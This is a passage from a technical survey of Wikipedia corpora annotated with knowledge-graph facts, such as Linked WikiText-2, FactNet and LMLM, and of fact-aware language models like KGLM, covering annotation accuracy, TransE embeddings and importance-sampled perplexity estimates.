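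A related error occurs when the graph has several relations between the same two entities. Immanuel Kant was born and died in Königsberg, so the sentence "Kant was born in Königsberg" would also get a label for his place of death. Distant supervision also misses facts that are not in the graph, however plainly a sentence states them.

*T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018) aligns 11 million Wikidata triples with 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts, the short introductions to articles. The abstracts contain 6.2 million sentences, so there are nearly two triples per sentence. T-REx was about a hundred times larger than any earlier dataset of its kind. On the project's page, *A Large Scale Alignment of Natural Language with Knowledge Base Triples*, the researchers point out limits of two earlier datasets: Google-RE had few relations, and FB15K-237 came without the original documents.

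Elsahar and colleagues also had crowdworkers evaluate the alignments, whereas the quality of many earlier datasets was unknown. Abstracts are a favourable test for distant supervision because they mostly state basic facts about their subject, which Wikidata also tends to record. A sentence that mentions a person and a city is more likely to state a birthplace in an introduction than halfway through an account of the person's travels.

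The abstracts in T-REx average two sentences, but Logan and colleagues needed whole articles, where a fact's subject and object can be several paragraphs apart.

### A graph that grows with the article

*Barack's Wife Hillary* presents Linked WikiText-2, which Logan and colleagues built with a program that processes one article at a time. The program first identifies the entities, using the same three kinds of source as LMEnt: Wikipedia's own links, an entity linker (neural-el) and a coreference program (Stanford CoreNLP).

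Next, the program reads the article token by token and collects triples in a local graph. At token $t$, this graph contains every triple whose subject the article has already mentioned:

$$\mathcal{KG}_{<t} = \{(p, r, e) \in \mathcal{KG} : p \in \mathcal{E}_{<t}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{<t}$ is the set of entities mentioned before token $t$. If the entity at token $t$ is the object $e$ of one of these triples, the program labels the mention "related" and records the triple's relation $r$ and its subject $p$, which the paper calls the parent. Otherwise, it labels the mention "new". In either case, the program adds the entity's own triples to the local graph so that it can link later mentions to them. When an article mentions an entity again, a special "reflexive" relation connects the entity to itself.

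This is still distant supervision, but the subject can come from anywhere earlier in the article instead of from the same sentence. This lets the program connect "Nintendo" in the fifth paragraph with a game named in the first. It also makes the typical error more likely, because an entity mentioned that far back may have nothing to do with the current sentence.

Finally, the program uses string matching to find entities the linker missed and to annotate dates and quantities, which have no links because they are not entities. For entities, it searches for the aliases listed in Wikidata. For dates, it generates all the ways of writing them, so that 7 December 1941 matches "December 7, 1941", "7-12-1941" and "1941". For quantities, it uses a software library that supplies the different names of units, such as "g" and "gram". The program keeps Wikidata's precision and doesn't convert units,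 so a height in feet will not match a height that Wikidata records only in metres.

Matching on the year alone is convenient but risky. If an article on Super Mario Land also mentioned an unrelated event from 1989, the program could label that mention of the year as the game's publication date too.

### Super Mario Land, annotated

Logan and colleagues' example sentence describes Super Mario Land as a 1989 side-scrolling platform game that Nintendo developed and published as a launch title for its Game Boy handheld console. Their annotation follows, in word order.

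| Words | Mention type | Entity or value | Relation | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Super Mario Land" | new | Super Mario Land (Q647249) | none | none |
| "1989" | related | 21 April 1989 | publication date | Super Mario Land |
| "side-scrolling" | new | side-scrolling game | none | none |
| "platform video game" | related | platform video game | genre | Super Mario Land |
| "Nintendo" | related | Nintendo | publisher | Super Mario Land |
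| "launch title" | new | launch title | none | none |
| "Game Boy" | related | Game Boy | platform; manufacturer, reversed | Super Mario Land; Nintendo |
| "handheld game console" | related | handheld game console | instance of | Game Boy |

At the start the local graph is empty, so "Super Mario Land" has to be new. Its triples then account for "1989", "platform video game" and "Nintendo". Once the program reaches "Nintendo", the company's triples are also available, so "Game Boy" can be explained both as the game's platform and as a Nintendo product. Wikidata records the manufacturer on the console's page, as (Game Boy, manufacturer, Nintendo), so the program has to follow that relation backwards to get from Nintendo to the Game Boy.

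The remaining words, including "published", have no annotation. The program attaches a triple to the mention of its object, here "Nintendo", not to the word that expresses the relation. This placement suits a model that predicts text from left to right, because the triple is useful when the model must produce the name. The placement is less useful to someone who wants to know which words are the evidence for a fact.

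"Side-scrolling" and "launch title" should not be labelled new. Both describe the game, but the program found no triple connecting them to it. Logan and colleagues acknowledge mistakes of this kind and attribute them to missing links in Wikidata. Their text gives "side-scrolling" and "platform video game" as the examples, not "launch title", but their table lists "platform video game" as related, with the relation "genre".

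The sentence also states that Nintendo developed and published the game, but the annotation has only the relation "publisher", presumably because Wikidata did not name Nintendo itself as the developer. This gap is easier to overlook because the annotation already has a correct triple on "Nintendo".

### An explanation or a statement

Logan and colleagues describe the relations as plausible reasons why the text mentions an entity, which is a weaker claim than that the text states the fact. The weaker claim may be enough for their purpose. For example, Curie's birth in Warsaw helps explain why an article about her repeatedly mentions the city, even in a sentence about the Radium Institute. A language model that can look up her birthplace could predict "Warsaw" more easily in that sentence, although the sentence states a different fact.

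The difference matters for other purposes. Someone using the annotations to count how often a corpus states Curie's birthplace would get too high a number, and someone looking for false statements about it would have to read many sentences that make no statement about it.

Linked WikiText-2 has 600 articles for training, with 2,019,195 tokens, and 60 each for tuning and testing. In the training articles, 207,803 tokens, or just over 10%, belong to mentions of entities. There are 122,983 mentions of 41,058 entities, an average of about three per entity. The annotations use 1,291 relations.

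Logan and colleagues give no measured accuracy for the entities or relations when they describe the dataset. They call the annotations "rich and detailed" based on examples like the one above. They give a good reason to expect high coverage, which is that many Wikidata facts originally came from Wikipedia articles. But high coverage doesn't make the annotations correct, and the dataset combines the errors of a linker, a coreference program and a string matcher with those of distant supervision.

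### Whole articles and subject pages

WikiGraphs, a 2021 dataset from DeepMind, pairs each whole Wikipedia article with a subgraph, the small part of the Freebase knowledge graph that surrounds the article's subject. A model can learn from these pairs to write an article that fits a given set of facts. The dataset doesn't link individual triples to sentences, so it avoids wrong links, but it also can't be used to find the sentence that states a fact or to tell whether the article states it at all.

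In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) do locate each fact in the text, and on a far larger scale. They searched 316 language editions of Wikipedia for 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata, using copies from November 2025. For each statement, they searched only the page about its subject in each language that has one. For the platform of Super Mario Land, for example, they would search only the articles about that game.

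This restriction makes the subject much easier to identify. On a page about Marie Curie, "She was born in Warsaw" is probably about Curie, so the program only has to find the object. However, the restriction also excludes statements about the subject on other pages. If the article on the Game Boy mentions that Super Mario Land runs on it, FactNet will not include that sentence as evidence of the game's platform.

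If the object is an entity, the program searches for a link to that entity's article. If it is a date, a number or another literal value, the program searches for that value in infoboxes (the boxes of basic facts beside many articles), tables and sentences. It checks only that the value is present, not what the sentence states about it. The program found 3.01 billion matches and stored each with its exact location in the text.

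Human annotators then judged 4,200 of the matches.

| How the program found the fact | Share of matches | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the object | 35% | 97.3% |
| An infobox field | 20% | 94.4% |
| A date, number or other value in the text | 35% | 88.9% |
| A weak match in the article's introduction | 10% | 80.8% |
| All matches | 100% | 92.1% |

A precision of 97.3% for links is surprisingly high for a method that ignores the verb. Wikipedia usually links an entity only at its first mention, which probably helps. An article on a scientist usually first mentions her birthplace in the sentence about her birth, and later sentences about visits to the city have no link to match. Dates and numbers do not have this safeguard, which may be why their precision is lower.

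FactNet's overall precision is 92.1%, so around 240 million of its three billion matches are wrong. It also misses an estimated 24% of facts, from 17% in the best-resourced group of languages to 36% in the least-resourced. Shen and colleagues examined 300 of the unmatched facts and found that the most common cause, at 45%, was different wording in the article. Missing entity links accounted for 18%. Dates and relations between people are especially likely to go unmatched.

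These figures are the best available indication of how well distant supervision works on Wikipedia, but they don't apply to ordinary web pages. A forum post or news story has no single subject with its own Wikidata item, few of its names have links, and it has no infobox. A fifth of FactNet's matches are in infoboxes rather than running text.

### Language models as annotators

A language model can read a sentence and write down the fact it states, whether or not the fact is in a graph. It would easily recognize that the sentence about the Radium Institute describes a journey, not a birth.

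Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, annotated about three billion tokens of Wikipedia to train models, called LMLMs, that look facts up instead of memorising them. Each annotated fact consists of an entity, a relation and a value. The annotator inserts a database query (the entity and relation) and its answer (the value) just before the words that state the value. In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", it inserts the query (Napoleon, Birth Date) and the answer "August 15, 1769" after the word "on".

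Annotating the whole corpus with a large model would have cost too much, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small sample and trained a smaller model to imitate it. The paper's main text says the sample was 1,000 documents, but the appendix describes 2,000 passages, half from Wikipedia and half from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

GPT-4o's annotations had a flaw because GPT-4o saw the whole passage, while a language model generating text has only the words so far. For example, in a sentence that begins "Released in 1989, Super Mario Land", GPT-4o could put the query (Super Mario Land, Release Date) before "1989", but a model writing the sentence can't be expected to make that query before reaching the game's name.

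To remove such queries, Zhao and colleagues trained a "corrector", the open eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, on 19,000 passages annotated by GPT-4o. They deliberately stopped training early, presumably so that the model would learn what a normal query looks like without memorising the odd ones. The corrector then predicted the entity and relation in each query from the text before it, and the researchers discarded the 10% of queries with the highest loss (the hardest to predict). This also removed queries that were badly formatted or too specific.

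They trained a second copy of the same Llama model on the cleaned sample, then used it to annotate the full corpus. It extracted 54.6 million triples.

The appendix reports a quality check on 200 held-out passages. It measures how well the annotator predicts GPT-4o's queries, with lower loss being better.

| Annotator's training | Loss on queries, Wikipedia | Loss on queries, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
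| Both kinds of passage, with the corrector's filter | 0.079 | 0.122 |
| Both kinds of passage, without the filter | 0.082 | 0.130 |
| SQuAD passages only | 0.118 | 0.181 |

Adding Wikipedia passages to the training sample evidently helped much more than filtering did. The filter's small benefit is also uncertain, because the researchers cleaned the test passages too. If they used the corrector for this, an annotator trained on the corrector's output would have an advantage on the test.

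More importantly, the check doesn't measure how many of the triples are correct. An annotator that copied GPT-4o's mistakes perfectly would get an excellent score. The check also doesn't measure how much text the annotator never processed. Zhao and colleagues cut off every document after 1,024 tokens. Researchers who later rebuilt the pipeline, some of them from the original team, found that this had discarded about half of the available text.

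### Verbatim spans with questions

That later work, *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also replaces triples with a looser format. Each fact is now a span of the original text paired with a question that the span answers. In a sentence about the painter Stefan Gierowski, for instance, the span "21 May 1925" is paired with the question "When was Stefan Gierowski born?" Facts no longer have to consist of an entity, a relation and a value, so the format can also cover what a protocol does or how many medals a team won.

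Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, annotated a sample of 60,000 documents, three quarters of them educational web pages and the rest Wikipedia articles. Its long and fairly strict instructions required each span to be as short as possible while still making sense on its own, so "25 medals in total" is better than "25". The question had to name its subject instead of using a pronoun, and could not contain information from later in the document. These rules were intended to prevent the problem that the corrector was meant to fix afterwards. Gemini became noticeably worse as documents got longer, so the researchers gave it 512 tokens at a time within one conversation.

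They then trained two small models on the sample. A span tagger labels each token as the beginning of a fact, the inside of one, or neither. A question generator with 1.5 billion weights then writes a question and a reworded answer for each span. Dividing the work saves computation because the generator doesn't have to write out the document again. It also guarantees that every span is verbatim, since the tagger outputs only positions in the text. An annotator that reproduces the whole document with queries inserted can accidentally change the wording, especially in a long document.

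Feldman and colleagues used these two models to annotate Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of web pages. The models extracted about 240 million facts from Wikipedia alone. The older pipeline, which the team rebuilt so that it no longer cut documents short, extracted about 145 million triples from the same text.

The quality check in their appendix is more informative than the one for LMLM. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, judged 790 annotations from the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles and searched for facts that the annotators had missed. The span, the question and the reworded answer were all correct in 76.1% of the annotations. Precision was 89.1% by a more lenient standard, which only required an annotation to pick out a real fact that was not a duplicate. The annotators missed only 19 of 723 facts altogether.

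The most common mistake was tagging too much. The two small models produced 790 annotations, compared with Gemini's 620 on the same text, and almost a third of the 189 faulty annotations marked something that was not a fact worth looking up. Others had a question that did not match the span or that revealed a fact that appears later in the text. For example, an article on the botanist Arun Kumar Sharma states that he became an assistant lecturer in 1948 and, further on, that he became a reader in 1962. The question generated for the first post was "What position did Arun Kumar Sharma hold before becoming a reader?"

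The precision and recall figures depend on Claude's judgement, because the researchers themselves reviewed only some of the 25 documents. Claude also compiled the list of facts that the annotators should have found. All 25 documents came from Wikipedia, but most of the annotated text is from the web, where errors are probably more common.

FactNet's 92.1% and the newer corpus's 76.1% measure different things, so they don't show that distant supervision is more accurate. An annotation in the newer corpus has three parts that can each be wrong, while a match in FactNet only has to point to text that supports a given triple. FactNet also starts from facts that Wikidata's editors have already entered. Language models that extract facts from text have no such list, so if a page gives the wrong year for a game's release, the wrong year goes into the database. Distant supervision would normally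 leave that sentence unlabelled because no triple matches it.

### Strings instead of QIDs

Neither of these corpora uses Wikidata's identifiers. In LMLM's database, an entity is a name such as "Napoleon" and a relation is a phrase such as "Birth Date". In the newer format, the entity's name is part of the question and has no separate field.

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the LMLM paper, reports 9.5 million entities and 8.5 million relations in the 54.6 million triples. If these are all different strings, as seems likely, a relation occurs about six times on average. Linked WikiText-2 uses 1,291 relations, and FactNet, with 1.7 billion statements, uses about 12,100. The researchers had told GPT-4o to use standardised, reusable names, but it chose them one passage at a time, without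 a fixed list. As a result, two models trained on the annotations used different names when writing about the footballer Ko Itakura. One looked up his "Current Team" and the other his "Team".

Values have a similar problem. In the example the researchers gave GPT-4o, Beyoncé's occupation is the single string "singer, songwriter, record producer, actress". A knowledge graph would normally hold this as four triples, each linking her to an item for one occupation, and a program could follow those links to find other singers. With strings, the program would have to split the list and could match other singers only if their annotations used the same words.

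Identifying entities by strings brings back the ambiguity of names that entity linking is meant to remove. Zhao and colleagues had to match names approximately to find how often the entities in their database occur in Wikipedia, whereas with QIDs they could have looked the numbers up. They also list errors from approximate matching as a limitation of their method, since their models use it to find facts.

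Feldman and colleagues found a clear case among their model's wrong answers. Asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, who did write a book with that title. The expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman, and at least five books share the title. Identifiers would have kept these books separate in the database, so that a program could detect the ambiguity and ask which one was meant. They would not have shown which book the question was about, because the question itself is ambiguous.

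Someone could run an entity linker on the strings afterwards, but this would be harder than linking the original text. A linker uses context to tell one *Rage* from another, and a triple with only a title, a relation and an author's name provides very little. It would make more sense to link the entities while the document is still available and store the QID with each fact. If Wikidata has no entry for an entity, the string would be stored instead.

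## Can a model choose a fact before it writes the word?

In Linked WikiText-2, each triple is attached to the word that names its object, so the fact that Nintendo published Super Mario Land is attached to the word "Nintendo". This lets a model predict the word in two stages, first picking a fact and then a word that expresses it. Several groups built models of this kind between 2016 and 2019. Their scores are now only of historical interest, because both the networks and the baselines they beat were tiny by present standards. But these models are still the most direct attempts to put entities and facts into the training objective.

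### One topic and its facts

*A Neural Knowledge Language Model* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2016) describes a model, the NKLM, trained on the openings of Wikipedia articles about film actors. The NKLM receives an actor's facts from the Freebase knowledge graph, 79 on average, and writes the article one word at a time. A program labelled the training text by matching strings in it to the facts. In "Rogers was born in Latrobe, Pennsylvania in 1928", it attached Fred Rogers's birthplace to "Latrobe" and "Pennsylvania" and his year of birth to "1928", and marked words such as "was" as expressing no fact.

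The core of the NKLM is an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and keeps a summary of the text so far in a vector called the hidden state. The NKLM uses this vector to predict a fact, and then to predict whether the next word should come from that fact or from a fixed vocabulary of common words. If the word comes from the fact, the model predicts its position in the object's name rather than the word itself, so it can write names that never occurred in training. For example, after copying "Michelle" from (Barack Obama, married to, Michelle Obama), it predicts "second word" instead of "Obama".

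With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, the NKLM had a test perplexity of 43.6, against 86.4 for an LSTM without facts. Copying accounts for most of the NKLM's advantage. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the plain LSTM scored 39.4, an NKLM that used facts but could not copy scored 38.3, and the full model scored 28.0.

Some of the advantage came from information that a writer would not have. Ahn and colleagues had added the entities linked from the actor's own Wikipedia page, which gave away many of the names in the text. Hayashi, Hu and colleagues (2019) removed these entities in *Latent Relation Language Models*. In their version of the test, the NKLM's perplexity rose from 57.1 to 90.4, though a plain LSTM was still much worse at 207.5.

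Missing facts also caused errors. The NKLM wrote that the actress Louise Allbritton was born and died in Oklahoma. She died in Mexico, but Freebase had no place of death for her, and the model apparently used the nearest fact about a location. A more basic restriction is that the NKLM must be given the topic in advance and can use only facts about that topic.

### Tracking entities without a graph

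*Dynamic Entity Representations in Neural Language Models* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2017) introduced EntityNLM, a model that tracks entities through a document without using a knowledge graph. Along with each word, it predicts whether the word belongs to a mention, which entity the mention refers to, and how many words of the mention remain. In "John wanted to go to the coffee shop", John is entity 1 and the coffee shop is entity 2. At "the", three words of the mention remain, counting "the" itself. When "it" appears in the next sentence, the model should pick entity 2 again.

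EntityNLM gives each entity a vector and updates it at every mention by mixing in the current hidden state. A new entity's vector starts close to a general average, so anything specific to that entity comes from the document. The model can learn that the coffee shop sells good beans if the text says so, but it has no outside source for the shop's address.

EntityNLM was trained on about a million words with expert coreference annotations. In simple stories about everyday activities, it predicted the next entity correctly 74.2% of the time, close to the 77.4% that people achieved. Its perplexity was 131.6, only slightly better than a plain LSTM's 134.8.

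*Entity Decisions in Neural Language Modelling* (Kunz and Hardmeier, 2019) did not reproduce even this small gain. Its version of EntityNLM had a perplexity of 131, although the model was given the correct entities at test time. A plain network did better, scoring 121 with 64 hidden units and 96 with 512. Making the entity models larger did not produce a similar improvement.

Kunz and Hardmeier attributed the problem to the step that predicts whether the next word belongs to a mention. Their EntityNLM had a precision of 39.0% and a recall of 53.9% at this step, whereas it picked the right entity in 67.8% of cases. An error in the first step leads to errors in the later ones, and the first step is very hard because the model can use only the preceding words. After "He was told that", for example, the writer may continue with a name, a pronoun or an adverb.

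### From "published by" to "Nintendo"

*Barack's Wife Hillary* presents the knowledge graph language model (KGLM) together with Linked WikiText-2. KGLM tracks entities through a document, as EntityNLM does, and copies names from facts, as the NKLM does. Nobody has to supply a topic, because KGLM can use the local graph, which holds the triples of every entity mentioned so far.

The sentence about Super Mario Land illustrates the steps, starting just after "developed and published by". KGLM splits its hidden state into three parts: $\mathbf{h}_{t,x}$ for predicting words, $\mathbf{h}_{t,p}$ for parents and $\mathbf{h}_{t,r}$ for relations. It first uses $\mathbf{h}_{t,x}$ to predict the mention type, which can be "new", "related" or no mention. The correct type here is "related", because the next word, "Nintendo", names the object of a triple in the local graph.

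KGLM then picks the parent, the entity that the fact is about:

$$p(p_t) = \operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{v}_p \cdot \mathbf{h}_{t,p})$$

Every entity in the text so far is a candidate, and $\mathbf{v}_p$ is the candidate's vector. The softmax gives most of the probability to the candidate whose vector has the largest product with $\mathbf{h}_{t,p}$, which should be Super Mario Land. The relation follows in the same way:

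$$p(r_t) = \operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{v}_r \cdot \mathbf{h}_{t,r})$$

This time the candidates are Super Mario Land's relations in the graph, such as genre, platform, publication date and publisher. After the words "published by", KGLM picks "publisher", which leads from the parent, Super Mario Land, to Nintendo. If the game had two publishers, KGLM would choose between them at random.

Only now does the model produce a word. For a word like "by", which mentions no entity, it uses a softmax over its ordinary vocabulary. For Nintendo, it adds the tokens of all the company's aliases to that vocabulary. It also uses a learned matrix to combine $\mathbf{h}_{t,x}$ with the entity's vector. With the result, $\mathbf{h}'_{t,x}$, it scores each alias token $a_j$ for copying:

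$$p(x_t = a_j) \propto \exp\left[\sigma\left((\mathbf{h}'_{t,x})^{T}\mathbf{W}_{\text{copy}}\right)\mathbf{a}_j\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_j$ is a vector that another LSTM computes from the alias, $\mathbf{W}_{\text{copy}}$ is a second learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is a function that keeps the numbers within a fixed range. KGLM then adds Nintendo's triples to the local graph.

A "new" mention has no parent, so KGLM must choose among all the entities in the graph:

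$$p(e_t) = \operatorname{softmax}\big((\mathbf{h}_{t,r} + \mathbf{h}_{t,p}) \cdot \mathbf{v}_e\big)$$

The sum in this formula imitates TransE, the method that supplies the vectors. TransE learns them from Wikidata's triples alone, before KGLM sees any text. It tries to arrange the vectors so that adding a relation to a parent gives the object. For a triple $(p, r, e)$, it measures the error as a squared distance:

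$$\delta(p, r, e) = \lVert \mathbf{v}_p + \mathbf{v}_r - \mathbf{v}_e \rVert^2$$

Making this distance small for true triples is not enough, because giving every entity the same vector and every relation a zero vector would achieve that. TransE therefore compares each true triple with a false one, $(p', r, e')$, in which a random entity replaces the parent or the object:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\; \gamma + \delta(p, r, e) - \delta(p', r, e')\right)$$

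Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, with Super Mario Land at (1, 2), "publisher" at (3, −1) and Nintendo at (4, 1). The true triple has a distance of 0. If Sega were at (4, 1.5), the false triple with Sega would have a distance of 0.25. With the margin $\gamma$ at 1, as in the experiments, the loss is 0.75, and training moves the vectors until the false triple's distance exceeds the true triple's by at least 1. The real vectors had 256 numbers each, and the researchers kept them fixed while training KGLM so that the model could also handle entities absent from its training articles.

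### Training with the annotation, testing without it

Despite the number of steps, KGLM is easy to train, because Linked WikiText-2 records the right answer to each one. The loss is

$$\ell = -\sum_t \log p(x_t, \mathcal{E}_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathcal{E}_{<t})$$

Suppose KGLM gives "related" a probability of 0.8, Super Mario Land 0.9, "publisher" 0.7 and the word "Nintendo" 0.95. The joint probability is the product, 0.48, and its logarithm is the sum of the four logarithms. Training can therefore treat each step as an ordinary prediction with a known answer. When the annotation has two explanations, as it does for "Game Boy", the researchers add their probabilities.

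Evaluation is much harder because perplexity depends on the total probability of the words, counting every way the model could produce them. KGLM could also produce "Nintendo" as a new entity, through another triple, or as an ordinary vocabulary word. Its probability for the text is the sum of $p(x, \mathcal{E})$ over all possible annotations. Even with only two options per token, a 20-token sentence would have more than a million annotations. The sum also has no convenient shortcut, because each choice of entity changes the local graph and so the options for the rest of the article.

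The researchers therefore estimated the sum by importance sampling. A second model, the proposal distribution $q$, draws $N$ likely annotations for the text, and the estimate is

$$p(x) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\mathcal{E} \sim q} \frac{p(x, \mathcal{E})}{q(\mathcal{E} \mid x)}$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for $q$ drawing some annotations more often than others. For example, if a text has just two possible annotations, with joint probabilities 0.03 and 0.01, the true total is 0.04. If $q$ draws them 60% and 40% of the time, dividing each joint probability by its $q$ gives 0.05 and 0.025. Over many draws, these ratios average $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.025 = 0.04$, the true total.

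*Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2016) had already used this method for a model that generates sentences together with their grammatical structure. According to that paper, $q$ must be able to produce every structure with non-zero joint probability, samples must be quick to draw, and the probability of each sample must be known. For KGLM, $q$ is a variant of KGLM's network that predicts a token's annotation after seeing the token. This is far easier than predicting the annotation first, as KGLM does, because the word "Nintendo" largely determines which entity it mentions.

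### Perplexity with and without unknown words

KGLM had a much lower perplexity on the test articles than the plain AWD-LSTM network. The researchers also tested EntityNLM and EntityCopyNet, a reduced KGLM that treats every mention as new. EntityCopyNet can pick any entity and copy its aliases, but it never uses a relation.

| Model | Perplexity | Unknown-penalised perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| KGLM | 44.1 | 88.5 |
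| AWD-LSTM | 74.8 | 165.8 |
| EntityCopyNet | 76.1 | 144.0 |
| EntityNLM | 85.4 | 189.2 |

EntityCopyNet's result suggests that entity links alone did little to improve ordinary perplexity, and that most of the gain came from the relations between entities. This is probably partly because Wikidata's facts often come from Wikipedia, so the local graph may already contain many of the facts that come next in a test article.

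The right-hand column corrects a flaw in perplexity for models with a fixed vocabulary. Such models replace every word outside the vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. A plain model can then get a good score on a rare surname by predicting "unknown", which is useless to a reader, while a model that gives a lower probability to the actual surname gets a worse score. Unknown-penalised perplexity divides the probability of the unknown token among all the words it replaces:

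$$p_{\text{UPP}}(\text{unknown}) = \frac{p(\text{unknown})}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of different words outside the vocabulary. If 20,000 words share the token and a model gives it a probability of 0.1, each word gets 0.000005. A model that copies the right surname with a probability of 0.05 is then well ahead.

Ahn and colleagues' experiments illustrate why the correction matters. When they enlarged the vocabulary from 5,000 to 40,000 words, the plain LSTM's ordinary perplexity rose from 27.5 to 86.4 because fewer words counted as unknown. Its penalised perplexity barely changed, from 118.3 to 116.9. The penalty is somewhat arbitrary because it treats all unknown words as equally likely. Hayashi and colleagues instead used a small model that spells unknown words letter by letter.

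Models that build rare names from pieces of words don't have this problem. They also have less need to copy names from outside the vocabulary, which was one of KGLM's main advantages over AWD-LSTM, but they still have to find the right name.

### How firm is 44.1?

Logan, Gardner and Singh (2020), who had helped create KGLM, later checked how much the estimate depended on the sampling. In *On Importance Sampling-Based Evaluation of Latent Language Models*, they kept the trained model and test articles the same and changed only the estimation method.

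They varied the temperature, which makes $q$'s choices more random as it rises, and tried a version of $q$ without access to upcoming tokens. They also compared averaging over samples of the whole test corpus with averaging separately for each stretch of text. The separate averages should be better, because a sample of the whole corpus is only useful if it contains good annotations for every text at once.

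| Proposal distribution | Perplexity, whole corpus at once | Perplexity, each text separately |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead, temperature 1.0 | 48.2 | 36.6 |
| Looks ahead, temperature 1.1 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| Looks ahead, temperature 2.0 | 170.0 | 90.7 |
| Does not look ahead | 86.8 | 71.9 |

These are all estimates of one number, KGLM's true perplexity on the test articles. Looking ahead makes $q$ more likely to sample relevant annotations, but it gives KGLM no unfair advantage. The probabilities in the numerator still come from KGLM, and dividing by $q$ corrects for how the annotations were sampled.

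The errors also tend to go in one direction, because an estimate that misses the few annotations with most of the probability makes the text look less likely than it is. Logan and colleagues proved in 2020 that the estimated perplexity is, on average, an upper bound on the true one. By this argument, the lowest figures in the table are the best estimates, and the original 44.1 probably understated how well KGLM predicted the text.

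However, the estimates were still falling when the researchers stopped drawing samples, so nobody knows where they would have settled. The bound also holds only on average, so it doesn't guarantee any single estimate. Logan and colleagues tried a method that does give a guarantee, which adds up the probabilities of only the most likely annotations a search could find. It gave KGLM a perplexity of 152.6, twice that of AWD-LSTM, though this probably reflects how many annotations the search left out.

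Computation was also a serious obstacle. Two of the paper's graphs, both for the simpler EntityNLM, took a week on 15 graphics processors. Computing a plain network's exact perplexity takes only one pass through the text.

### Six sentences with a gap

The researchers also tested whether KGLM got facts right. They chose six relations from Freebase, wrote one template for each, such as "X was born in", and filled in real people, places and books. They judged by hand whether the predicted next token was correct. They compared KGLM with other models, including a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 had been trained on over 8 million web documents, and KGLM on 600 Wikipedia articles.

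The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model's most likely token was correct and, in brackets, the percentage in which the correct token was among its five most likely. One version of KGLM received the correct entity for X, while the other relied on automatic linking.

| Fact to complete | GPT-2 small | KGLM, correct entity | KGLM, automatic linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a nation | 6 (7) | 0 (0) | 0 (4) |
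| Place of birth | 14 (14) | 94 (95) | 85 (92) |
| Date of birth | 8 (9) | 65 (68) | 61 (67) |
| Spouse | 2 (3) | 2 (2) | 1 (19) |
| State a city is in | 62 (62) | 9 (59) | 4 (59) |
| Author of a book | 0 (0) | 61 (62) | 25 (28) |
| Average | 15.3 (15.8) | 38.5 (47.7) | 29.3 (44.8) |

AWD-LSTM, trained on the same text as KGLM, never ranked the right token first. It usually predicted "the", "a" or the unknown token instead.

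KGLM did well on facts about births and authors, even for obscure people and books. It completed "Bob Dylan was born in" with "Duluth", while GPT-2 answered "New", presumably for New York. But KGLM failed on some of the best-known facts in the test. It continued "The capital of India is" with "a", and placed St. Louis in the state of "Oldham".

*Barack's Wife Hillary* explains that KGLM made errors on states because it picked the wrong relation, although the graph had the right facts. In the example about India, the error apparently came earlier, when KGLM predicted an ordinary word instead of a mention. The correct state was still among KGLM's five most likely tokens 59% of the time. A store of facts is therefore of limited use to a model that cannot select the fact a sentence needs, and 600 articles provide few examples of most of the 1,291 relations to learn from.

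Automatic linking lowered the score for people's place of birth only from 94% to 85%, but it lowered the score for books from 61% to 25%. Book titles are often ordinary phrases or names that other works share, which makes them harder to link.

The gap between the averages could have been much larger or smaller with a different set of six templates. Most of GPT-2's 15.3% comes from its score on states. Without that relation, its average falls to 6.0%, while KGLM's with the correct entity rises to 44.4%. Judging only one token also favours a model that names the answer immediately. GPT-2 continued "Ulysses is a book that was written by" with "a", which might have led to a true description of James Joyce. The scoring was also lenient, as the paper counts "1981" as a correct completion of "Paris Hilton was born in", a template about places.

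More importantly, KGLM could look up answers in Wikidata during the test, while GPT-2, a larger model, had to rely on what it had learned in training. The experiment shows that training on only 600 annotated articles can teach a model to select and copy facts, which is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model learns more facts from annotated text than from plain text.

### Adding up every reading exactly

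Latent relation language models, from Hayashi and colleagues, avoid both the fixed annotation and the sampling. The model returns to the NKLM's setting, in which someone supplies the topic $s$ and its triples $G'$. But it never treats one annotation as correct. During training it adds up the probabilities of every way in which the words and the facts could have produced the text:

$$P(X \mid G', s) = \sum_{Z} P(X, Z \mid G', s)$$

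Each $Z$ divides the text into spans, each of which is either a single word from the vocabulary or a complete name that the model copies from one of the triples. A program still has to find the names in the training text by string matching, which makes the usual mistakes. For example, "New York" matches both the state and part of "New York City Council". But here a match only adds a possible reading, and the model can learn to give that reading a low probability.

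The exact sum is feasible because the topic's facts are the same throughout the article and each prediction depends only on the preceding words, not on how the model produced them. All readings of the text up to a given point can therefore share one total, $\alpha_i$, the probability of the first $i$ tokens by any route:

$$\alpha_i = \sum_{\text{spans from } \ell \text{ to } i} \alpha_{\ell-1}\, P(\text{span} \mid x_{<\ell})$$

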